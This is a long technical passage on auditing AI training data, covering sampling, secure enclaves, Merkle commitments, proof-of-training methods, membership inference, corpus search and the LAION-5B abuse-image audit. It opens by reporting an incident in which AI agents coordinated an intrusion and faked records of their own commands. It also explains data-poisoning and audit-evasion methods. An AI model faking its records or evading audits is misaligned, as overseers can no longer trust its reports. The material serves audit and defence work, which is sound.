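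*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the evidence available to the investigators changed over three visits. The original plan was for two days on site. The investigators first had about 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They tested whether the selection was complete using a copy of the message board where the agents had coordinated. They drew 100 messages at random, found 15 that concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

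OpenAI then invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time they could trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and they estimated that the set covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. They learned only on this third visit that agents had faked some records of their own commands, which affected about 7% of the transcripts. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, its report would have relied on a minority of the evidence and missed the faked records.

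OpenAI limited the public report to 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report quoted over 100. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A summary by Greenblatt (2026) under the same title attributes about 5% of the agents' activity in the incident to that model, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They also write that their awareness of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

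The investigators praised OpenAI for sharing more data when asked, and I see no sign in their account that OpenAI chose the first set to mislead them.

The mistake was an ordinary one: a keyword search that seemed sensible missed most of the relevant records. A developer selecting a "relevant" subset of its training corpus could easily make the same mistake. An auditor can test for it in the same way, by checking the subset against a list of documents that the developer did not choose.

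### Arrangements that limit exposure

Developers and auditors can limit what the auditor sees in several ways. The main reasons for doing so, given in NTIA's report, are to protect trade secrets, controls against misuse, and the privacy of people in the data.

| Arrangement | What it hides | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Secure room | Little while the auditor is inside, but text can't leave | Anything that needs more time, outside tools or absent experts |
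| Remote queries | The text of the documents | Anything the auditor didn't think to search for, and very small groups of documents |
| Secure enclave | The text from the auditor, and the auditor's test from the developer | Anything the agreed program doesn't measure |
| Sampling by a third party | Everything outside the sample, and often the sample too | Rare documents |

**Secure rooms** give auditors the best chance of noticing something unexpected, because they let auditors read a document, follow a lead and change the search. The main limit is time. An auditor who spends a minute on each document reads about 500 in a working day, so they still depend on software to choose what to read. The developer may also work out what an auditor suspects by seeing which software the auditor requests and which passages they ask to take away.

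**Remote queries** let an auditor search the corpus without direct access to it. The auditor sends a query to the developer's server, which runs it over the corpus. A fixed rule or a human reviewer then checks the result, and the auditor receives only a count or an approved extract. Suppose a query finds 41,200 documents that mention both a certain virus and a certain laboratory technique. The count doesn't show whether these are news stories, review articles or working protocols. A count of zero is also hard to interpret, since the query may have missed documents that use a different spelling or language. The auditor should therefore include control queries for documents known to be in the corpus.

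Counts can also leak private details. If 58 documents mention a clinic, and 57 mention the clinic but not a certain patient, then one document mentions both. A server can prevent this by withholding counts below a threshold such as ten, by blocking pairs of queries that differ only slightly, or by adding random noise to every answer. These defences also make rare content harder for an auditor to find. A threshold of ten would hide nine copies of a dangerous protocol, and with enough noise the auditor couldn't tell nine copies from zero.

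Cheng and colleagues suggest another way to restrict the system's answers: returning a document's source but not its text. Their report is about training data attribution, which means finding the training examples that most influenced a given output. An auditor could enter a worrying output from the model and learn which sites or archives contributed to it. Cheng and colleagues estimated in 2024 that preparing a large model's corpus for this would take about as much computation as pretraining, plus about a petabyte of storage for 60 billion text sequences. At the time, nobody had established how accurate the faster methods were on the largest models.

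**Secure enclaves** are protected areas of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner can't read them. The auditor and developer first agree on a program and compute its hash. The enclave loads the program and the chip signs its hash, so both sides can confirm that the agreed program is running. The developer then supplies the encrypted corpus, the auditor supplies an encrypted test, and the enclave releases only the agreed result. This is particularly useful when the test is also sensitive. A child-protection organisation could check a corpus without giving the developer its hash list, and a government could search for a weapons technique without disclosing which one.

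An enclave can't make up for a badly chosen test, and the auditor can look at surprising documents only if the program allows it. The developer and the auditor also have to trust the chip. Researchers with physical access to a machine have extracted secrets from such chips, so it would be safer for a third party to host the machine than for the developer to host it. The signed statement covers only the program, so the auditor needs separate proof that the developer loaded the real corpus.

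**Sampling by a trusted third party** means that someone whom both sides accept draws documents at random, reads them and reports the results. The third party needs a complete list of document identifiers, and should draw from it before the developer knows which documents it will have to produce. This works well for estimating common things, such as the share of pages with phone numbers, but very badly for finding a few planted documents. If *k* of the *N* documents in a corpus are planted, a random sample of *n* documents includes at least one of them with probability of about

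1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ

If 400 planted pages were among the 3.87 billion documents of the final Olmo 3 mix, a random sample of 100,000 documents would have about a 1% chance of including at least one. An auditor would need to sample about 29 million documents for a 95% chance. If the auditor could use collection dates and domain records to narrow the search to 2 million suspect pages that include all 400, a sample of about 15,000 would give the same 95% chance.

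The New York Times case also shows how a sample can go wrong after both sides agree on it. The sample was 20 million ChatGPT conversations, not training data. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI replaced more than 1.7 million of the selected conversations because it had deleted some and had trouble processing others, and the resulting sample underrepresented conversations that drew on live web content. OpenAI then used an AI tool to make over 19 billion redactions, and the judge called the data "unusable". An audit agreement should require the developer to preserve the whole corpus before anyone draws the sample, and to report every substitution. It should also let the third party test the redaction tool on a few hundred documents before the developer applies it to all of them.

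An auditor who can choose among these arrangements should combine them. Counts over the whole corpus can show where to look, a secure room lets the auditor read the data itself, and a random sample lets the auditor estimate how much the search missed.

### Access to the removed documents

The documents that a filter removed are harder to share than the full corpus, because the filter has gathered the dangerous text in one place. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they removed for this reason. If a classifier did the filtering, its scores also rank the documents by how strongly it flagged them.

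Withholding dangerous text may not keep it from attackers if the raw corpus is public. A list of the removed documents' web addresses is then almost as useful to an attacker as the documents, and so are the file names and line numbers that copyright inspectors record. Publishing the filter creates a similar risk, since anyone with the raw corpus and enough computing power can run it and keep what it removes. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this risk when they released their code. This seems reasonable for a broad filter that also removes many harmless documents, but it would be harder to defend for a precise classifier trained on real weapons protocols.

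An auditor needs very little of this collection. A random sample of 1,000 removed documents is enough to estimate the filter's precision to within about two percentage points if that precision is around 90%. Estimating recall also requires samples of the documents the filter kept, which are no more dangerous than the corpus the model trained on. Neither estimate requires the highest-scoring documents as a group. A developer could therefore let vetted subject experts read the random sample in a secure room and take out only their labels, without text, addresses or scores. Auditors can't use this method for child sexual abuse material, which they are generally not allowed to view.

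The developer also has to decide whether to keep the removed documents. Deleting them removes a target for thieves, but nobody can then check the filter's precision unless the developer can reconstruct the set from the raw data. One compromise is to draw the audit sample before deletion and store it encrypted, with the key split between the developer and an outside body so that neither can open it alone. The outside body should draw the sample itself, because no one can draw another after the deletion.

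## Checking that the data shown is the data used

A developer could show an auditor a clean corpus and train the model on a different one. Inspecting the files in a secure room or sampling them at random would not reveal the switch, because the auditor sees only the files the developer provides. The auditor needs evidence that the files have not changed since training, and that the training run used these files and no others. Cryptography can easily show that the files are unchanged, but it is much harder to prove that the training run used exactly those files.

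### Commitments and Merkle trees

Before the audit, the developer publishes a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the data. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a commitment must be hiding, so that nobody can learn anything about the data from it, and binding, so that the developer can't later produce different data that matches it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard method of hashing the data together with a random number. The hash makes the commitment binding, and the random number makes it hiding, because without that number anyone could hash a guess at the data and compare the result with the commitment.

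If the developer hashed the whole corpus as one file, it would have to hand over the whole corpus to prove anything about one document. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose the corpus has four documents, A, B, C and D, and H is the hash function.

1. The developer hashes each document, which gives a, b, c and d.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair: ab = H(a, b) and cd = H(c, d).
3. It hashes the two results together and publishes the outcome, the root: H(ab, cd).

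To prove that C is in the corpus, the developer hands over C, d and ab. The auditor hashes C to get c, combines it with d to get cd, combines that with ab, and checks the result against the published root. The auditor never sees A, B or D. If the developer had changed even a comma in C after publishing the root, the result would not match it.

The proof stays short as the corpus grows. For the billions of documents in the final Olmo 3 mix, it would need 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte. The developer should add a separate random number to each document before hashing it, since an auditor who receives a document's hash could otherwise test whether the document is a particular web page.

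A published root makes sampling much safer because the auditor can then draw document positions at random, and the developer can't swap the chosen documents for cleaner ones. But Xu and colleagues say the layer in their own system establishes the integrity of a record and doesn't prove that anyone did the computation correctly. A developer could commit to a clean corpus and train on a different one, and every Merkle proof would still be valid.

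Committing to more of the training run doesn't fully solve this. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), point out that if the developer produces all the commitments, those commitments can describe a consistent training run that never took place. They propose an independent witness, such as a device that records the traffic between the developer's machines during training.

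### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for a protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. The developer provides a training transcript, which contains the data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals), and the verifier tests whether the transcript is genuine. A government that instead repeated every developer's training would need as much computing power for audits as all the developers combined.

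Their first measure removes the developer's freedom over chance. Training starts from random weights and takes the documents in random order, and a dishonest developer could choose both so that a false transcript leads to the real model. The protocol therefore derives them from a seed that depends on every document:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here *r* is a small number that the developer may choose, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Changing one bit of one document produces an unrelated data order. If the developer later substitutes a clean corpus, its checkpoints will no longer fit the order in which the model should have seen the data.

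The second measure tests that fit, using the model's memory of recent text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. Choi and colleagues define memorization of a document as the average loss on held-out documents minus the loss on that document. They found that memorization peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document and then fades. The verifier can therefore check whether memorization of each portion of the declared data peaks when the developer says the model trained on it. In experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, they detected checkpoints faked by interpolation by testing 1% of the data. They estimate that these new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training run, not counting any retraining of suspicious stretches.

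The method is weakest at detecting undeclared extra data, because the verifier can't test for memorization of documents it doesn't know about. It can still detect large additions. When Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared computer code to one stretch of training, the weights moved unusually far during that stretch, and retraining it gave a different result. A modest addition to a few stretches would go undetected. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't yet find copyright violations or backdoors, so it would probably miss a few hundred planted pages. It also requires the developer to disclose its full data, weights and code, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the training data depends on the model's own behaviour.

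### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a program that closes part of this gap by running alongside the training and recording every step. The GPT-2 experiments saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

1. It records fingerprints of the current weights, of the next batch of data, and of the optimizer state, which is a set of running averages that the training algorithm keeps.
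2. The developer carries out the step, and the program records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. A random draw, computed from the record so far and a secret key, decides whether to replay the step. The developer can't know the outcome before the fingerprints are fixed.
4. In a replay, the program repeats the step with the declared batch and compares the results.
5. It signs the entry and links it to the previous one with a hash, so that nobody can remove or alter an entry later.

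The fingerprint of the weights has to be quick to compute, since a model may have billions of weights. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the result. Liu and Sharma prove that a change can leave this fingerprint unchanged only if it alters many weights, and such a change is easier to find with a spot check.

The system fingerprints the data in two ways. It hashes the whole batch, and it also hashes every run of tokens of a fixed length, producing a list that a verifier can use to look up a passage without having the corpus. The verifier can run an inclusion query to check whether the model trained on a passage, or an exclusion query to check whether the developer kept it out. Both queries depend on exact wording, so a paraphrase of a dangerous protocol would not match the original. With only the final weights and the record, the system protects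 against undeclared additions. Protecting against a developer falsely claiming to have left something out also requires access to the training data.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, replaying 1% of steps. They detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. In the main test at 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. An academic or open-weight developer could tolerate this overhead. But nobody has shown that the figures hold at the scale of Reflection AI's Beam, which has about 250 times as many parameters.

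A simplified calculation shows how much protection random replay gives. Suppose a replay always exposes a false step. If the program replays each step with probability *p*, then *k* false steps all escape with probability

(1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 300, the chance of escaping detection is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Ten false steps would escape 90% of the time, and a single one 99% of the time. A dishonest developer would therefore do best to put its undeclared data into as few steps as possible, whereas Liu and Sharma spread their test attacks evenly over the run. Each step of the GPT-2 run by Choi and colleagues used 491,520 tokens, enough for 400 planted pages of about 1,200 tokens each. It would be worth testing whether pages planted in a single step would still change the model as intended.

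The bound that Liu and Sharma actually prove is much weaker. Leaving out negligible terms, it is

(1 − *p* × *g*/*N*)ᵏ

where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *g* is the smallest number of weights that a change can alter without showing in the fingerprint. The fraction appears because each replay puts only one randomly chosen weight on record, and this may be the only thing that gives away a hidden change. Take 2 billion weights and, for illustration, *g* = 22. Then 300 false steps could escape with a probability above 99.99999%, so as a guarantee the bound is nearly worthless.

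However, it describes an unusual attack, in which the developer would have to alter a few weights in a way the fingerprint can't register and leave the optimizer state exactly as honest training would have left it. Training on undeclared documents normally changes the optimizer state too, and a replay compares all of that state. When it does change, the proof gives a factor of 1 − *p* per step, so the simple formula is a fair guide to undeclared data. The evidence on direct tampering with the weights is experimental. Liu and Sharma tried to change a 100-million-parameter model's behaviour while keeping its fingerprint the same, and the system detected every meaningful change.

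The system also depends on the verifier having the initial weights, because a developer could hide earlier training in them. The verifier must also count an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise, a developer with a 5% chance of escaping detection on each attempt could keep restarting quietly and expect to succeed after about 20 attempts.

The most doubtful assumption concerns the recording program, which runs on the developer's own machines. The security proofs assume that a cryptographic proof system protects this program, but the version Liu and Sharma timed uses white-box cryptography instead, which scrambles a program so that its owner can't extract the secret keys inside. The low overhead was therefore measured on a version that the full security proof doesn't cover. Liu and Sharma did not conduct a full professional security audit. They gave an AI model, Kimi K3, eight hours to forge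 a record, and it failed, but a strongly motivated developer could spend months trying.

### Why zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a committed corpus produced a committed model without revealing either, and the auditor would not have to trust the developer's software or hardware.

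The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. At the same thousandfold slowdown, proving the 47-day pretraining run of the larger Olmo 3 model would take almost 130 years on the same hardware. This estimate is optimistic because pretraining updates every weight.

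Xia and colleagues give four reasons why producing the proof is slow. Proof systems use exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, while AI chips specialise in fast, low-precision arithmetic. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the computation. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, this meant allocating about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The developer must then commit to all these values. Finally, the values often don't fit in the chip's memory, so the machine spends time moving them in and out.

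For short fine-tuning runs, developers can feasibly prove that they trained on the dataset they committed to. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a 2025 paper on such proofs for LoRA, reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step and under a fifth of a second to check the final proof. A run of 1,000 steps would need roughly five to nine hours of proving. An auditor worried about a small, sensitive fine-tuning dataset could reasonably ask for such a proof.

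In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove a model's test performance rather than its training run, because they consider proving full training impractical at the scale of language models. They note that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes per step even for VGG-11, a fairly small image model. In their protocol, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how the model scores on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The proof shows how the committed model performs but doesn't show which data it was trained on.

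Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are more hopeful. They propose that the developer publish hashes of intermediate results during training, then prove only the parts of the run that the auditor picks afterwards. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, and that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. No working system exists yet, and they list 13 open problems. The design also leaves out much of current practice, because it doesn't cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token.

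Trusted hardware, such as the secure enclaves described earlier, is the other way to check this. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that current versions typically don't suit the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

### When the auditor has only the model

An auditor without a transcript or access to the data can still test the finished model for traces of a text, a method called membership inference. Models tend to predict text they were trained on slightly better than comparable new text, so a surprisingly good prediction is evidence that the text was in the corpus. The simplest score is perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts the text on average. Another, Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, on the theory that an unseen text will contain some very unlikely ones. The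 auditor needs the model's token probabilities to compute either score.

Tests can make these methods look far better than they are. Testing them requires texts that were in the corpus (members) and texts that were not (non-members), and the easy way to choose these is by date. BookTection, a collection of book excerpts, treats 105 classic books published by 2021 as likely members and 60 books from 2023 as non-members. A program could separate many of these by their style or their references to recent events, without any evidence of what the model was trained on. The model may also predict the older books better simply because their language is more familiar.

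A fairer test uses members and non-members from the same source. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) ran this kind of test on Pythia-6.9B with scientific papers from the Pile, a public corpus. The model was trained on all of the Pile except an official held-out portion. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 50%. Perplexity reached 53% and Min-K% 54%. Either method would give almost no useful evidence about whether a single paper was in the training data.

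Niu and colleagues improve on this in two ways. They split each document into chunks, combine several scores for each chunk, and give extra weight to the few chunks with strong evidence, because a model may have memorized only a few passages of a long paper. They also control the rate of false accusations, which matters if a finding could end up in court. To do this, they score a set of calibration documents that they know were not in the corpus. For each suspect document, they compute

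*p*-value = (1 + number of calibration documents that score at least as high) ÷ (number of calibration documents + 1)

If 2 of 99 calibration documents score at least as high as the suspect document, the *p*-value is 3/100. An auditor who flags only documents with *p*-values of 0.05 or less will wrongly flag a non-member at most 5% of the time. A standard procedure then uses the *p*-values to list suspect documents while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of non-members on the list. A separate test compares a whole collection with the calibration set, so it can combine weak signals from many documents.

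The table gives results from three case studies. The last two columns are for collections of 30 to 100 documents, half of them members. They use a 5% limit on false alarms for the collection test and a 10% false discovery rate for the list.

| Data and model | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Collections detected | Members on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, pretraining of Pythia-6.9B | 76% | 16% | About 75–100% | Under 10% |
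| Synthetic web text, fine-tuning of Pythia-2.8B | 85% | 15% | 97–100% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers, fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 53% | 100% | About 75% |

Fine-tuning data is easier to detect, probably because the model trained on it repeatedly (ten times for the synthetic text and twice for the medical records). For pretraining data, the method can often detect that a collection contains training documents but can identify very few of them. Its failure to identify a document is therefore only weak evidence that the developer didn't use it.

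The results also suggest that this method would often fail to catch a faulty filter. If a filter let through a tenth of the documents it should have removed, a tenth of that collection would be members. In the synthetic-text study, the collection test detected membership at that level only 9–26% of the time, and detection would probably be harder still with pretraining data.

All the error guarantees hold only if the calibration documents are interchangeable with the non-members among the suspect documents. Niu and colleagues warn that differences in topic, time or source can change the scores even if the model trained on none of the documents. They saw a mild version of this in the medical study, where filling the calibration set mostly with long answers raised the share of false accusations above the promised 10% in collections with few members. To combine the scores, the auditor also needs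 some documents whose status is already known. Niu and colleagues suggest using older public text as likely members and text published after the model's release as non-members, but this brings back the difference in dates that makes the easy tests misleading. An auditor would do better to ask for documents that the developer randomly held out of the corpus, ideally under a commitment made before training.

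### What a valid certificate can miss

Even a flawless cryptographic proof establishes only the specific statement it was written to prove. In July 2026, Luck and colleagues showed how a developer can exploit this in audits that use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a private model's accuracy, fairness or privacy. They assume the developer sees some or all of the audit data before committing to its model, which is common when auditors use public benchmarks or reuse their tests.

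The attack forges the training data but follows the training procedure correctly. Suppose an insurer must prove that its model judges claims accurately, but wants to deny most of them. It puts the audit cases into the training data with the correct answers, and surrounds each one with slightly altered copies labelled "deny". A decision tree trained correctly on this data is right about every audit case and denies nearly everything else. The insurer can truthfully prove that it trained the model correctly on the committed data and that the model passed the audit. In one experiment, a model certified at over 99% accuracy scored below 30% on new cases of the same kind. Statistical comparisons of the training and audit data don't reliably detect the attack, because the developer can add more copies of the audit cases until the two datasets look alike.

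Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and judged six of them at least partly vulnerable, though some of the six were described too vaguely for a firm verdict. The cryptography itself was sound in every case. They prove that testing is secure when the test data is independent of both the model and its training data. In practice, the developer must commit before the auditor draws fresh test data, and the auditor must not reuse that data once the developer has seen it. The protocol of Liang and colleagues already follows this order.

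The same weakness would affect an audit of a dangerous-knowledge filter. A developer that knows the test questions could remove only the documents that answer them and leave the rest of the subject in place. A proof of training data would correctly confirm that the model trained on the declared corpus, but the auditor would still have to search that corpus to find the remaining documents.

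## Searching a corpus too large to read

One person reading 500 documents each working day would need about 8,000 years to read a billion. An auditor therefore has to read a random sample, search the whole corpus by machine, or do both. Machine search can find rare documents that a sample misses, but only if they resemble what the auditor thought to look for.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose an auditor reads *n* randomly chosen documents and finds nothing bad. If a share *p* of the corpus is bad, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any share that would make the result less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of about

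*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After a clean sample of 100,000 documents, the share of bad ones is probably below 3 in 100,000. In a corpus of a billion documents, that still allows about 30,000 bad ones.

Like the 400 planted pages considered earlier, a set of 250 planted documents would almost certainly escape such a sample, which would contain 0.025 of them on average. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a few hundred planted documents can affect models of very different sizes, so sets this small matter.

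The limit of 3/*n* also assumes that the reader recognises every bad document. If the reader misses a fifth of them, the limit rises from 30,000 to 37,500. A sample drawn from a list of distinct documents shows what the corpus contains, but the model may have trained on some of those documents seven times and on others not at all. To estimate the share of bad text in training, the auditor should sample from the final training mix, including repeats.

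### Searching every document

Counting is the simplest way to examine a whole corpus. For *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built tools for counting and searching and ran them on ten public corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. Among other things, they counted the documents of each length. They expected a smooth curve, so a spike at one length suggested text that a program had generated or cut off. In the Pile, nearly 1% of documents were exactly 8,194 characters long, because they came from a set of mathematics problems truncated to that length. In C4, a web corpus without exact duplicates, spikes revealed pages built from templates, including some from a phone directory with one page per number.

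Counts like these can reveal a problem that nobody suspected. They might expose planted pages that someone had mass-produced carelessly, but they wouldn't expose a few hundred planted pages of varied length and wording.

**Exact-phrase indexes** let an auditor look up particular text. One common type, the suffix array, lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted entries are *a*, *ana*, *anana*, *banana*, *na* and *nana*. Sorting puts the two places where "ana" occurs next to each other, so a program can count the matches by finding only the first and last. It finds each by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion entries.

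*Infini-gram* (2024) describes indexes of this kind that cover 5 trillion tokens. On one large corpus, the system counts a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average. It needs 7 bytes per token, so an index of the final Olmo 3 mix would take up about 42 terabytes. In *Infini-gram mini* (2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues adapted a compressed index from genetics that takes up only 44% as much space as the text. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one large machine, and estimated that all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days. An auditor with a modest budget could therefore index most corpora, if the developer allows it.

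The compressed index is slower. Counting a short phrase takes up to 0.4 seconds, and retrieving a 3,000-character document takes up to 4.5 seconds. The index is also impractical for finding documents that contain two separate phrases, such as the name of a virus and the name of a laboratory technique. The original system can do this, as can the conventional search engine that Elazar and colleagues used. For a safety audit, being able to search for two phrases together is probably worth the extra storage, because single terms tend to match far too many harmless documents.

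An exact search misses any copy that differs from the query, even by a capital letter. Xu and colleagues partly solved this problem when they searched web corpora for questions from well-known AI tests. They took a 50-character piece starting at each word of a question, and counted the question as present if at least 80% of its pieces occurred somewhere in the corpus. In one 17-terabyte web corpus, they found 27.7% of a sample of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. Between 1% and 3% of all matches were coincidences, depending on the corpus. An auditor could search for a known dangerous document in the same way. The search would find copies with a few altered words, but would miss paraphrases, translations and copies with a change in every line.

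**Keyword and classifier scans** flag a broader range of documents. A keyword scan flags every document that contains listed words, in any order, while a classifier can also flag documents that contain none of them. The choice between them can greatly change the result. When Elazar and colleagues measured toxic language in ten corpora, a classifier flagged between 1% and 16.5% of documents, and a word list flagged between 0.01% and 16.6%. A reported share of "toxic" or "dangerous" documents therefore means little unless the reader knows which detector produced it. Both methods also tend to fail on languages, slang and spellings that their makers didn't plan for.

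Only small classifiers that need little compute are practical for a whole corpus. Reflection AI used three of them to sort 97 billion web documents by subject, but had a larger model judge the quality of only a few thousand documents per subject. A model that judged 1,000 documents a second would need about three years to judge them all. The company improved the small classifiers using documents on which they disagreed with the larger model. Auditors can use a similar method, since documents on which two detectors disagree are much more likely than random ones to reveal a mistake.

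**Similarity search** finds passages by their meaning instead of their wording. A model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor supplies an example, and a program returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the example's. One embedding for every document in the Olmo 3 mix would take up about 8 terabytes, at 1,024 numbers of two bytes each. A single embedding for a long document combines all its contents, so a dangerous paragraph in a 300-page thesis might not affect it much. Embedding each passage separately solves this but takes far more storage.

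The table shows what each method would probably do for an auditor looking for the sentence "Store the vaccine between 2 and 8 degrees."

| Text in the corpus | Exact phrase | Keyword "vaccine" | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the vaccine between 2 and 8 degrees. | Found | Found | Found |
| STORE THE VACCINE BETWEEN 2 AND 8 DEGREES. | Missed if case matters | Found if case doesn't matter | Probably found |
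| Keep the doses in a refrigerator but never freeze them. | Missed | Missed | Probably found |
| Guarde las dosis en el refrigerador. | Missed | Missed | Found if the model handles Spanish |
| The vaccine arrived late, the minister admitted. | Ignored | False hit | Probably ignored |

Similarity search does best here, but it returns a ranking without a natural cut-off, so someone has to decide how far down the list to read. The results also depend on the examples supplied, so an auditor who supplies only examples about viruses is unlikely to find material on nerve agents.

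### Working back from an output

Training-data attribution starts from the model's output, whereas the searches above start from text the auditor already suspects. Attribution ranks training documents by influence, meaning how much the model's behaviour would change if it had trained without each one. Cheng and colleagues sort the methods into three families.

- **Retraining** measures influence directly, by training many models on different parts of the data. One such method trained over 100,000 networks, which is out of the question for a large language model. It is still useful on small models as a check on the other methods.
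- **Similarity** methods compare the output with each document, often using the model's internal representations. They are comparatively cheap but don't really measure influence. If a thousand pages state the same fact, removing the one most similar to the output would change almost nothing.
- **Gradient** methods estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining. Cheng and colleagues consider one type, influence functions, the most promising for large models.

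A gradient is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, showing how a small change in that parameter would change the model's error on a given text. An influence function combines the gradient of the output, *g*(output), with the gradient of a training document, *g*(document):

influence ≈ *g*(output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × *g*(document)

The score is large when training on the document moves the parameters in a direction that affects the output. H is a table that describes how the gradients change as the parameters move. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too large to store for a model with billions of parameters, and researchers use approximations instead.

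Attribution needs about as much computation as pretraining, mostly because it requires computing a gradient for every document. Each gradient is far too large to store, so Cheng and colleagues describe compressing it to about 16,000 numbers. The compressed gradients still take up about a petabyte. Once these are stored, attributing a new output requires only computing its gradient and searching for the closest stored ones.

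Compression makes the results less accurate, and in 2024 Cheng and colleagues expected accurate attribution on the largest models to be two to five years away. They considered it already plausible for fine-tuning data, which is far smaller. Influence functions also can't show whether a document mattered more early or late in training, which makes them less useful for investigating the annealing data.

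The main limitation of attribution for an auditor is that it needs a worrying output to trace. It could help explain a known fault, but it won't find a hidden behaviour that nobody has triggered. Auditors can first look up long phrases from the output in an exact-phrase index, which takes less compute. This shows whether the model copied a passage, but not whether it learned the content from text that was worded differently.

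### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Hash matching, the usual way to find known illegal images, uses either cryptographic or perceptual hashes. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only identical files and almost never produces a false match. Elazar and colleagues checked for false matches in text by repeating their duplicate count with different settings. The counts for all of the more than 7 billion hashes stayed the same, so there were probably no accidental matches. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays similar when someone resizes or slightly edits the picture, so it finds more copies, but it needs a similarity threshold, as in Amazon's scan.

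The 2023 audit of LAION-5B used both kinds. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, it began when the researcher Alex Champandard came across an image in the dataset with a Spanish caption that appeared to describe child exploitation, and tipped off Thiel at the Stanford Internet Observatory. A search limited to English keywords would have missed that caption.

The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view the material. They reported matches to the American clearinghouse and to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which confirmed them where possible. The team then ran a similarity search starting from the confirmed images. In one part of the dataset, 27 PhotoDNA matches led to 2,773 candidates, many of which may have been harmless, according to MediaPost's *AI Data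 Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.

404 Media reported that the audit found 3,226 suspected images and that outside parties confirmed 1,008 of them. The rest weren't necessarily false matches, since confirmation wasn't always possible. Stanford called its own figure a "significant undercount" because, according to IT World Canada, the hash databases were incomplete, many links had died, the researchers had no access to LAION's original images, and the classifiers that label images as unsafe were not very accurate. The audit covered only LAION's data, and Fortune (2023) noted that other public datasets may contain such images too.

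LAION published its cleaned release in August 2024. It compared the cryptographic hashes it had recorded in 2023 with hashes from three sources.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, without repeats | | 2,236 |

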